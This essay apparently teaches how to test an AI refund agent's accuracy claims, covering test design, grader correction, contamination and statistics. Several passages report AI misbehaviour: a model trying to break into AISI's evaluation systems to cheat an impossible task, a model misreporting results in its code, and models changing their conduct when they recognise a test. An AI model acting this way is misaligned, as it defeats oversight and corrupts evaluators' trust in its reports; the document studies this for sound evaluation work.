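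Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that the chain can fail even if there is good evidence for every link. In one of his invented examples, a model answers 90 percent of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers who review an application's memos catch 99 percent of its made-up citations. The reviewed memos can still be unreliable even if both findings are true. Suppose the application's search misses a decisive case on 20 percent of requests. A fifth of the final memos would be defective, and neither study would detect the problem, because the benchmark supplied the texts and the review study counted only made-up citations. Sellers of real legal research tools have based their advertising on similar reasoning, with poor results.

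In this example, the two studies have little in common beyond the subject of refunds, so their findings do not connect. Reynolds suggests checking each connection by comparing the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period on both sides. For the refund agent, the laboratory may have tested the model with all the order details supplied, while the shop's staff reviewed proposals from an agent that had to find the order itself.

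The chain can still break when all five match. Suppose that systems with higher benchmark scores make fewer errors in their drafts, and that reviewers catch 90 percent of errors on average across the same systems and requests. The better systems may make subtler errors, which reviewers tend to miss. The average then overstates how well review works for exactly the systems that a buyer would choose. Reynolds writes the relation as

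P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B)

where B is the benchmark score, D is the state of the draft, Z is the final result after review, and the sum runs over all possible states of the draft. The review study supplies only P(Z | D), the chance of a final result given the draft. The shop can safely use that in place of P(Z | D, B) if the benchmark score carries no further information about the review once the draft is known. With the refund agent, this condition would fail if a better model wrote more persuasive reasons for its wrongful refunds and staff approved them.

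Validity theory arguably covers this already. In educational measurement, Michael Kane's approach treats the use of a test score as an argument and requires support for every inference and assumption in it, which would include assumptions about how the pieces of evidence connect. Reynolds concedes this, but replies that Kane's advice to look for the weakest link assumes the evidence already forms a chain. Evidence about AI often comes from separate studies by different organizations, so somebody has to check whether it does.

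The objection seems correct in theory, but it does little to help a shop compare a laboratory's benchmark, a seller's trial and its own review records. The list of five things to compare is useful there, even if the principle behind it is old. Reynolds has not yet shown that people who use the procedure make better decisions.

The shop can often avoid the problem by taking a sample of its own requests, running them through the agent and the staff review, and counting the errors that remain. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the local study takes the place of the benchmark argument without confirming it. The shop would then have less need to know whether the benchmark predicts anything.

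### Rewriting the refund agent's claim

Reynolds also gives a model of a bounded claim. In his legal example, a firm claims that fewer than 3 percent of final memos will have a substantive defect. The claim covers one fixed version of the application, one written review procedure and one type of request in Ontario employment law. The shop can rewrite "handles refunds with 95% accuracy" in the same way. All the details here are invented:

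> From January 4 to March 31, 2027, the refund agent, in the configuration dated December 15, 2026, will decide at least 95 percent of refund requests correctly. This claim covers requests that customers send in English through the shop's chat window about orders placed directly with the shop. A decision is correct in only two cases. Either the payment ledger shows the amount that the return policy of December 1 prescribes, including no payment where none is due, or the agent passes to staff a request that the policy reserves for them.

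The claim applies only to the configuration of December 15. The population excludes marketplace orders, in line with the seller's stated limit, but includes customers who have lost their order numbers. The claim covers only English, so the shop cannot rely on it for customers who write in Spanish. The period includes the January returns, so the test has to include requests like those from last January.

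The outcome is the state of the ledger, so a message announcing a refund doesn't count. A needless handover to staff counts as an error, which settles the dispute between the two testers. Someone also has to decide what the policy calls for in each case. The shop could follow Reynolds's design, in which two experts separately work out the right answers before seeing the application's output, and mark the cases they can't agree on.

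The 5 percent tolerance counts all errors equally, but the shop may consider some worse than others. It could set separate limits for wrongful payments and wrongful refusals, which would also expose an agent that pays everyone. It could also name an error that good work elsewhere cannot offset, such as sending money to someone other than the buyer. Reynolds calls this a red line and points out that it is a rule for making the decision. Finding no such payment in a sample does not show that the rate is zero.

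Before testing, the shop should set the pass mark and decide which results would refute the claim and which would leave it unresolved. Otherwise the seller can rescue a failing claim by narrowing it. If the agent does badly on orders with several items, the seller may propose a claim about single-item orders only. The narrower claim can be a good one, but it needs to be tested on new requests, and the shop has to decide whether an agent that handles only those orders is still worth buying.

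Engineers in other fields have long written claims this way. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system has some property, such as safety. The ISO standard on assurance cases, 15026-2 (ISO, 2022), requires each piece of evidence to come with its scope, uncertainty and assumptions. The standard deliberately sets no requirements for the quality of the contents, so a claim can have every required part and still rest on a bad test.

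## Building and running the test before release

The rewritten claim defines a correct refund decision. The shop still has to collect requests, give them to the agent under the conditions a customer would meet, and find out what the agent did with each. It has just under three weeks, from the configuration date of December 15 until the claim takes effect on January 4.

### Listing the failures that matter

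The shop should begin with the mistakes that would harm someone, since these determine which requests to test and what to record. Palia and colleagues suggest writing down, for each risk, who or what could suffer, the bad outcome, where the problem enters, which limits on access or authority matter, and how the product could cause the harm. For example, a stranger might type another customer's order number into the chat and ask for the refund on a new card. The agent is allowed to pay only the buyer, but it could look up the order and pay without checking who is asking. From this entry, the tester can see the need to include requests from people who don't own the order, and to record where the money went as well as the amount.

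A general list of AI risks would probably have missed that entry, because such lists concentrate on what a model writes. In another example from Palia and colleagues, a tool that writes up medical visits transcribes fluently but saves the wrong dose in the patient's record. The shop's refund staff are a better source than a general list, since they know which mistakes have been expensive. They know less about mistakes that only a machine would make, so the shop should also ask the seller what has gone wrong for other customers.

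### Choosing the requests

The claim covers English chat requests about direct orders from January to March, so the test requests can come from the same months of last year. The shop lists every request that fits this description, including those that customers abandoned halfway, even if they never reached the refund records. It draws from the list at random, because if staff chose the requests, they would tend to pick the unusual ones they remember. Somebody then works out the right answer to each selected request under the current return policy. Last year's decisions are a poor guide, because the policy may have changed and staff make mistakes.

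A shop with no past requests has to write down the ones it expects, perhaps with help from a similar shop. The test result is then weaker evidence about live use, because nobody yet knows whether customers will make those requests in those proportions.

A random sample will contain few, if any, of the rare, serious cases on the list of failures, so the tester also writes some deliberately hard ones, such as the stranger with the order number or someone posing as the shop's manager. The shop should run these and report their results separately from the sample. If it mixed them in, the overall score would depend on how many hard cases the tester had time to write.

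Another drawback of old requests is that they contain only the answers the customer gave at the time. If the agent asks something the staff never asked, someone has to play the customer and reply. Staff can do this for a few dozen conversations, but for several hundred the shop may want to use a language model. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes a study by Seshadri and colleagues that compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on online retail tasks. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately hard ones. They were also politer than real people and asked more questions. Both the agents' success rate and the accuracy of the simulations were lower for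 speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English.

The refund agent's claim allows only 5 percent of decisions to be wrong, so a 9-point error in the test could easily reverse the verdict. If the shop uses simulated customers, it should have staff play the customer in some of the same cases and compare the results.

### Testing what customers will use

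Before running the test, the shop asks the seller for the exact version of the model and gets the seller to agree to change nothing until the test is over. A laboratory can update a model and keep selling it under the same name. The shop also decides in advance how to count interruptions. If the agent stops responding, the shop should count a failure, because a real customer would get no refund. If the shop's own test software crashes, the shop can run the case again. The shop restores the order database before each request, because a refund from one case could make the next look like a duplicate.

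The shop should send the requests through the chat window on its website. A developer interface would be quicker, but it may bypass instructions, checks and warnings that the seller has put between the model and the customer.

In 2024, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* described a test that put voting questions to AI models through developer interfaces, and Meta called the analysis "meaningless". The objection has some force, because a product can have features that its developer interface lacks. Shortly after the test, Anthropic announced a US trial of a pop-up that would send people who asked its chatbot Claude about elections to TurboVote.org, a nonpartisan nonprofit's website. A tester who asked the same question through the developer interface would get the answer without the pop-up.

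A tester who has to use the developer interface can put a sample of the same questions to the public product in the same week and compare the answers. The comparison has to cover more than error rates, because the answers may differ in other ways that matter to voters. Encarnación and colleagues found that ChatGPT's website and API differed in the web pages they cited. Such differences matter because a voter who gets a wrong date with a link to the county election office is better off than one who gets only the wrong date.

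The shop also has to decide what counts as an error, and a buyer learns very little from an error rate reported without that rule. Election tests have produced very different numbers partly because they counted different things. States United, an American nonprofit that works on elections, found that ChatGPT's rate of verifiable factual errors fell from 8.2 percent in the fall of 2025 to zero that winter. But when asked about races for governor, ChatGPT left out candidates in nearly 90 percent of its answers. Whether it did well depends on whether an incomplete list counts as an error, as a voter whose preferred candidate is missing would surely think it does. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36 percent of the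 answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90 percent failed once the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources. These studies used different questions and dates, so nobody can rank the chatbots by comparing their figures.

### Checking what the agent did

The shop scores the refund agent from the payment ledger. Palia and colleagues distinguish several kinds of evidence that testers easily confuse: what the agent says, the request it sends to a tool, the tool's reply, the resulting change in the system, and the judgement that the agent had the authority to make that change. The agent may announce a refund it never requested, or send a correct request that the payment system rejects. The ledger shows whether the shop paid, but the tester must check the payment against the return policy and the customer's identity to tell whether it should have.

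In τ-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents, a program compares the final state of a database with the state a correct agent would have left. The shop can do the same by writing down, before each run, what the ledger should contain afterwards. It should compare the whole ledger, not just the order being tested, because the agent might pay the right amount but also refund something else by mistake.

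Checking the ledger can pass a refund agent that has crashed, because the ledger will still be correct whenever the right decision is to pay nothing. Caban cites a review of ten agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38 percent of airline booking tasks. The shop can guard against this by first running a dummy agent that never pays anyone and reporting its score beside the real agent's. The shop also has to check the staff's queue, since the policy reserves some requests for staff and the ledger doesn't show whether those requests arrived.

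The ledger also doesn't record what the agent tells the customer. If the agent correctly refuses a refund but says the money is on its way, the shop will still get an angry message a week later.

### Correcting an automated grader

The shop therefore has to read the agent's replies or use an automated grader, a program (often itself a language model) that scores outputs. Graders make mistakes, but the shop can correct the overall score if it knows how often they make each kind.

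Suppose that a grader passes 97 percent of good replies and 20 percent of bad ones. These figures are invented. If 93 percent of the agent's replies are good, the grader rightly passes 0.97 × 0.93 of all replies and wrongly passes another 0.20 × 0.07. Together these come to 91.6 percent, so the grader makes the agent look slightly worse than it is. To recover the true rate, the shop reverses the calculation:

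corrected rate = (reported rate − 0.20) / (0.97 − 0.20)

With a reported rate of 0.916, this gives 0.93. The shop cannot add 1.4 points to every score from this grader, because the size and direction of the error depend on the agent. A much worse agent would produce many more bad replies for the grader to pass by mistake, so its reported score would be too high.

To find the grader's two rates, people have to score some of the replies without seeing the grader's verdicts. Bad replies are scarce. If 93 percent are good, a random hundred will include only about seven bad ones, far too few to tell whether the grader passes 20 percent or 40 percent of bad replies. The shop could add bad replies from an earlier version of the agent if they are about as hard to spot as the current ones.

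The correction applies only to the total and doesn't show which verdicts were wrong. It also assumes the two rates hold for all replies. If the grader is more lenient about disputed deliveries than about ordinary returns, the shop needs separate rates for each. And if a new version of the agent writes more persuasive excuses for its mistakes, the grader may pass more than 20 percent of the bad replies, so the shop has to measure the rates again.

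### How reliable the scores of agent benchmarks are

Evaluators often skip this check or do it badly. Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders, which subtracts the agreement they would reach by luck. If 93 percent of replies are good, a grader that passes every reply would agree with a human checker 93 percent of the time without detecting any bad ones, but its chance-corrected agreement would be zero.

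Caban also judged that about 80 percent of the papers used an unsuitable or incomplete measure of agreement, or none. This figure is much less certain, because Caban and three language models classified the papers independently and their estimates ranged from 61 to 84 percent. They agreed far more on whether a paper reported a chance-corrected measure. Neither figure describes the whole field, because Caban chose papers to illustrate the main problems, and one category consisted of benchmarks with mismatched measures.

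In the review of ten benchmarks that Caban cites, seven had flawed tasks, and seven had flaws in how they decided whether a task had succeeded, including arithmetic errors by the language models doing the grading. Caban argues that losses of validity from different sources multiply. If an evaluation loses 30 percent of its validity through the choice of tasks, 20 percent through simulated users and 25 percent through grading, it keeps at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42 percent.

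Caban presents this as a rule of thumb, and the numbers are hard to take literally because validity has no unit of measurement. Errors in a score can also cancel out. For example, simulated customers might make an agent look too bad on hard tasks and too good on moderate ones. But the warning is useful to a team that checks only its grader, because if the test requests are unrealistic, two graders can agree perfectly on a score that is a poor guide to how the product performs with real customers.

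Caban proposes that when a score decides whether to release a product, graders should reach at least 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. A comparison program produces the score from the ledger, so there is no agreement between graders to measure. The shop should instead have a person check a few dozen of the program's verdicts by hand.

### Reading the transcripts

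Testers should also read the logs of individual runs, starting with all the failures and a random selection of the passes. An agent can make the right refund decision for the wrong reason. For example, it might misread the purchase date on an order that was refundable anyway, but the same mistake will cause a failure when the date matters.

Transcripts also expose faults in the test. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, once ran a cybersecurity test that it had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model tried so hard to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. A tester who saw only the score would have recorded an ordinary failure and missed both the fault in the task and the model's response to it. AISI uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in large numbers of transcripts.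 Its staff revised the monitor several times and tested it on examples that people had found by hand, but AISI still treats the monitor's counts as a minimum. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, so monitors may miss more in newer models.

A quick reading can mislead too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) describes looking through runs in which a grader had accused Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 of cheating. The grader seemed to be wrong, judging by the model's own account of its work, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its code. Readers of the refund agent's transcripts should likewise check them against the ledger.

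### Test cases the agent has already seen

A test can also overstate a model's ability if the model's training data included the test cases, a problem known as contamination. Public benchmarks are especially vulnerable because their questions and answers circulate on the web, and laboratories train models on web text. A model that has memorized an answer may be unable to solve a similar problem with different details.

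The shop's own requests are private, but they can still leak. During setup, the shop may have given the seller last year's conversations so that the agent could look up how staff handled similar cases. If the test uses the same conversations, the agent can find the test request along with the staff's decision. The shop should draw its sample first and withhold it from the seller, or test with requests that arrived after the seller received its copy. If it is too late for that, the shop can compare the agent's results on requests the seller had with its results on requests the seller never saw. A large gap would suggest contamination, as long as the two groups are otherwise alike.

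Once the seller has adjusted the agent to pass the cases it failed, a better retest score on those cases is weak evidence of general improvement. The shop needs to withhold some requests from the seller for retesting, and eventually to replace the whole set.

### Agents that recognize a test

Even with new test cases, a model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic looks for this by reading a model's internal activity during behavioural audits. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the readings linked awareness of being in a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of the audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse. Deliberately hard cases may well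 make a model suspect a test, though an ordinary request to return a pair of shoes gives it little reason to.

Evidence from other models on the direction of the change is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to things like warnings and restrictions during long tasks, in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or a false one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

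peralice found a change in the opposite direction, in an experiment that peralice calls very tentative. Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely moved, from 57 to 53 percent. The two findings may be compatible, since this sentence hints at the purpose of the test as well as announcing it. The studies also used different tasks.

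A product that recognizes a test may therefore score worse than it would in real use. The refund agent, for example, might infer that it is in a fraud test and turn away honest customers. The shop can reduce this risk by using real messages, including their spelling mistakes, and putting plausible names and dates in the order database. It can also let the agent propose decisions on live requests for a week while staff continue to make the payments. If the proposals are right about as often as the test decisions on similar requests, the shop has some reason to believe that the test conditions made little difference.

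### The refund agent's results

The shop ran the agent once on each of 400 sampled requests and used the ledger to score its decisions. Forty of the requests were disputed deliveries, where the carrier recorded the parcel as delivered but the customer said it hadn't arrived. The figures are invented and exclude the deliberately hard cases.

| Requests | Number | Correct decisions | Share correct |
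|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cases | 360 | 342 | 95% |
| Disputed deliveries | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| All sampled requests | 400 | 372 | 93% |

The agent scored two points below the claimed 95 percent, though the shop has yet to work out whether chance could explain the gap. Disputed deliveries made up a tenth of the sample but produced 10 of the 28 errors. The agent got a quarter of these cases wrong, which a buyer could not tell from the overall figure alone.

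The shop should read the transcripts of all 28 errors before it takes these numbers to the seller. The agent may have accepted the carrier's account every time, which would be a fault in the product. But perhaps the copied database lacked the carrier's delivery photographs, which the agent would have in live use. In that case, the shop would have to repair the database and run all 400 requests again. If it reran only the failures, the score could rise even if the repair did nothing, because some of them might pass on a second attempt, while the requests that passed the first time would not be retested.

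## Working out how much a test result proves

The refund agent decided 372 of the 400 sampled requests correctly, or 93 percent, while its seller claims 95 percent. The shop has to allow for luck before it accuses the seller of exaggerating. Another 400 requests from the same list might have included a few more disputed deliveries, and the same agent would then have scored lower. Statisticians call this chance variation sampling error, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

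Published tests often leave out the statistics needed to judge how much their results prove. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count in which only 16 percent of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

### The range around a score

A confidence interval is a range of true rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. When each case either passes or fails, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

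(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed share of correct decisions, n is the number of requests, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With 0.93 and 400, the midpoint is 92.6 percent and the margin is 2.5 points, so the interval runs from about 90.1 to 95.1 percent. (The 95 in "95 percent interval" is a convention and has nothing to do with the seller's 95.)

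An agent with a true rate of 90.1 percent would score 93 percent or better in only about one sample in forty, and an agent with a true rate of 95.1 percent would score 93 percent or worse about equally rarely. Any true rate between those two could have produced the shop's result without such unusual luck.

The test therefore supports the claim that the agent is right at least 90 percent of the time. It neither establishes nor refutes 95 percent, which is just inside the interval. What happens next depends on the rule the shop set before the test. If the seller has to prove its claim, it has failed. That rule is harsh, though, because an agent that is right exactly 95 percent of the time would get the whole interval above 95 in only about one test in forty. A seller who expects such a test should therefore claim less than it believes the agent can do.

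If testers drew many samples and calculated a 95 percent confidence interval from each, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate. The 95 percent describes the method, not the chance that the true rate is between 90.1 and 95.1. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the second interpretation is a common misreading. A Bayesian interval, which starts from an explicit assumption about which rates are plausible, can be read that way. In the paper's simulations, both kinds of interval worked well.

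They mainly criticize the textbook interval, which is the score plus or minus 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem (the CLT of the title), by which averages of large samples roughly follow a bell curve. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, had recommended this approach for tests of language models. It is unreliable for small tests. If an agent gets all 20 questions right, the textbook interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that its true success rate is known exactly. In simulations with 100 questions, 95 percent textbook intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time.

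For the shop's 400 requests, switching methods moves each end of the interval by less than half a point. The choice matters more for small groups such as the 40 disputed deliveries. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives the example of an 88 percent score on 30 cases, where the textbook interval runs from 76.3 to 99.6 percent and the Wilson interval from 71.9 to 95.5 percent.

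Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many cases. Anglin calculated, using a close relative of the Wilson interval, that a tester who expects a rate of 90 percent needs 145 cases for a margin of 5 percentage points either way and 562 for a margin of 2.5.

The interval accounts only for chance variation in which cases were sampled. If the answer key was based on an old return policy, or an automated grader misjudged the replies, a larger sample would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

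### When nothing goes wrong

The worst mistake on the shop's list was sending money to someone other than the buyer. Suppose this never happened in the 400 runs (another invented figure). The observed rate is zero, but an agent that makes this mistake once in a thousand requests would probably also handle 400 without making it.

To find out how high the true rate could be, call it p. The chance that a single request goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n independent requests all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would be a 5 percent fluke:

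(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate after n cases without a failure is about 3 divided by n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, medical writers had discussed it as early as 1975, and it is now part of drug regulation, where it gives an upper limit on the estimated risk of side effects that nobody saw in a trial. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, which addressed those reporting no deaths, or even no complications, in their series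 of keyhole operations.

For the refund agent, the limit is 3/400, or 0.75 percent. If the shop handles 100,000 requests a month, a test with no failures is compatible with up to about 750 payments a month to the wrong account, though the true number may well be zero. A manager who reads "no wrongful payees in testing" would be unlikely to guess that hundreds a month are still possible.

To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, the shop needs 3/n to be at most 1/10,000, which takes about 30,000 cases without a failure. A shop of this size has enough old requests, and a program can check the payee each time. But the shop would have to use simulated customers for nearly all of those conversations, and they may not try what real customers do.

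How much a clean result proves also depends on whether the test could have caught the failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a treatment had no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the shop's test payment system can only return money to the original card, the 400 clean runs don't show whether the agent would send a refund to a different one.

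### How far a clean result should change the shop's mind

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the error rate, but the shop may also want to compare two specific rates. For example, it might tolerate a wrong payee in one request in 2,000 but not in one in 1,000. It can then calculate how much more likely a test with no wrong payees is at the first rate than at the second.

Kaur uses the likelihood ratio for this. It is the probability of the result if the risk is too high, divided by the probability of the same result if the risk is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way, and for a clean test, a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence of safety. Kaur works through a clean result on 520 cases, the size of a well-known safety benchmark, with failure rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent:

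0.999⁵²⁰ / 0.9995⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.594 / 0.771 ≈ 0.77

The worse system would get through all 520 cases without a failure 59 percent of the time, and the better one 77 percent of the time. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should therefore lower the chance that they have the worse one only from 50 percent to about 44 percent after a pass.

The same 520 clean cases are strong evidence when the rates in question are 1 percent and 0.5 percent. The ratio is then about 0.07, which cuts the odds of the worse system to roughly a fourteenth. A system that fails once in a hundred cases should have failed about five times in 520, so the absence of any failure is surprising. At these rates even a single failure would be evidence for the better system, since the worse one would normally fail more often. (The shop would still want to fix that failure.)

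The number of cases needed rises steeply as the failure gets rarer. A tester needs 458 cases without a failure to cut the odds that the failure rate is 1 percent rather than 0.5 percent to a tenth of what they were. The same comparison with half the rate takes 4,602 cases for a rate of 0.1 percent and 46,049 for 0.01 percent. Kaur concludes that the largest of eight safety test suites, with 2,100 cases, is big enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

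These numbers depend heavily on which alternative rate is chosen, and it is hard to distinguish a rate from half that rate. If the shop compared 0.1 percent with an agent that never fails, the ratio for 520 clean cases would be 0.59 instead of 0.77. A seller who reports a likelihood ratio should therefore give both rates.

Kaur also uses the losses from a wrong decision to work out how low the ratio has to be. Let L be the loss from releasing an unsafe system divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay, and O the odds, before the test, that the system is unsafe. Release makes sense once the ratio is at or below 1/(L × O). If L is 100 and O is 1, the ratio has to fall to 0.01. With rates of 1 and 0.5 percent, this takes 915 clean cases. The shop may find L hard to estimate, but it has to make some such judgement whenever it decides that a test was long enough.

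A more probing test can replace many routine ones. Suppose a fraud specialist would get a wrongful refund out of a bad agent 90 percent of the time and out of an acceptable one 10 percent of the time. If she tries and fails, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. By Kaur's calculation, about 4,400 clean benchmark cases would provide the same evidence when the failure rate in question is 0.1 percent. But if she would succeed against both agents 90 percent of the time, her failure would be no evidence, because she was equally unlikely to fail against either. The percentages are illustrative. To measure her success rate against a bad agent, the shop would need an agent known to be bad, and her success rate against an acceptable one is even harder to establish.

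All of these formulas assume that the cases are independent, meaning that once the overall rate is known, the outcome of one case doesn't help predict the next. If the specialist spends a day sending a hundred messages and adapts each to the agent's last reply, she has run one trial. A second trial has to start from the beginning, preferably with a different person who hasn't seen her notes. Kaur thinks evaluators who want a flattering result are most likely to misuse the method by counting the hundred messages as a hundred trials.

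### Requests that come in groups

Ordinary requests may not be independent either. Suppose the shop had picked 100 customers and tested four requests from each, instead of drawing 400 requests at random. A customer who writes in fragments may confuse the agent every time, so after two failures on this customer's requests, the shop would learn less from a third than from a failure on another customer's request.

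The within-customer correlation measures how alike the outcomes are. At 0, a customer's four requests are no more alike than anyone else's, and at 1, they all succeed or all fail together. If it is 0.2 (also invented), the shop calculates a design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of the score:

1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6

Dividing 400 by 1.6 gives 250, so the 400 requests carry as much information as 250 independent ones. If the correlation were 1, they would count as 100, one for each customer. If the agent again scored 93 percent, the Wilson interval with 250 in place of 400 would run from about 89.1 to 95.5 percent, and the shop could no longer say the test supports "at least 90 percent".

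The loss can be much greater in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts from four language models. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were worth about 407 independent ones. Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error, the usual measure of sampling error, on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. On another reading test, it raised the standard error by only a tenth. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models played games. Allowing for repeated trials of the same game and prompt made the intervals for individual models a median of 4.1 times wider.

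The effective size of a dataset depends on the question it is used to answer. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) gives an example in which 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for a question about the median and about 621 for one about the 95th percentile. The shop's figure of 250 therefore applies to the share of correct decisions. To find out how often customers wait too long for an answer, the shop has to estimate the correlation again.

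When failures come in groups, a run with no failures is more likely at any given failure rate, so the rule of three gives too low an upper limit on that rate. But the shop can't tell from such a run whether failures come in groups. When looking for rare mistakes, it is simpler to avoid the problem by testing only one request per customer.

Readers of published results should also check what the evaluator counted. Kaur describes a figure in Anthropic's 2023 report on its Claude 2 model. Of 328 difficult prompts, four led to a response that Anthropic's scoring judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of these were harmful. The share of prompts that lead to a harmful response is somewhere between 0.33 and 3.09 percent, but the report doesn't give enough information to work out the share of responses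 that are harmful, which is what users would notice.

### These requests or requests like them

So far, the shop has treated its 400 requests as a sample of something larger, but it could also ask only how well the agent does on these 400. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-3, distinguishes these two measures. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the items in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all potential items similar to them.

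Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different intervals even when the score is the same. If the refund agent always made the same decision on the same request, a single run would give its exact accuracy on these 400 requests, with no sampling error. Its accuracy on similar requests would remain uncertain, because the shop could have drawn a different set. Two systems can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark even when the evidence doesn't show which would do better on similar questions. A buyer nearly always wants generalized accuracy, because customers will send new requests.

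To estimate generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues propose using generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. These models estimate each AI system's ability and each question's difficulty, and treat the questions as random draws from a larger population. Keller and colleagues tried this method on 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The estimates were similar to those from simple averages, but the intervals were narrower. They were narrower because the method makes extra assumptions about the data, which evaluators can partly check.

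Mixed models also give information about the questions. According to NIST, the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. A set of models averaged roughly 83 percent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on reading small tables and the other on logical fallacies. On the tables, they tended to get a given question consistently right or consistently wrong. On the fallacies, a model was more likely to change its answer when given the same question again. The average doesn't show this difference, which would matter to the shop because it can route a known type of difficult request to staff but not mistakes it can't predict.

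The shop's test cannot make this distinction because it ran one agent only once on each request. A mixed model would have little data to fit, and a Wilson interval is enough. Arawjo adds that the NIST study covers only right-or-wrong scores, and that very small benchmarks limit what any method of this kind can do.

### Claims and the evidence they need

The table shows these methods applied to claims the shop or the seller might make about the refund agent. The numbers of clean cases hold if the requests are independent and drawn at random from those the claim covers.

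| Claim | Evidence needed | The shop's invented result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can get a disputed delivery wrong | One case confirmed in the ledger, with the test setup ruled out as the cause | 10 errors in 40, once the shop has checked the transcripts |
| At least 90 percent of decisions are correct | A 95 percent interval entirely above 90 | Supported: 90.1 to 95.1 |
| At least 95 percent of decisions are correct | A 95 percent interval entirely above 95 | Neither established nor refuted |
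| At least 90 percent are correct, from a test of 100 customers with four requests each | The same interval, calculated from the effective number of cases | Not supported if the correlation is 0.2, since 400 cases count as 250 |
| Fewer than 1 in 100 requests lead to a payment to the wrong account | About 300 clean cases | Supported: none in 400 |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 do | About 30,000 clean cases | Not supported |
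| The odds of a wrong-account rate of 0.1 percent, as against 0.05 percent, are a tenth of what they were | About 4,600 clean cases | Not supported |
| The agent never pays the wrong account | A verified control in the payment system; no number of clean cases is enough | Not supported |

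## Checking that the product performs consistently

The shop ran the refund agent once on each of its 400 requests, and 93 percent of the decisions were correct. If the shop ran the same requests again, the agent might make the same errors or entirely different ones, and the score could be 93 percent either way.

In this invented example, an erratic agent and a steady agent both score 93 percent. The erratic agent has a 93 percent chance of getting any request right, regardless of its earlier decisions. If the shop sends each request five times, the erratic agent gets all five decisions right on only about 70 percent of requests (0.93⁵). The steady agent always fails the same 7 percent of requests and always gets the rest right, so it gets all five decisions right on 93 percent.

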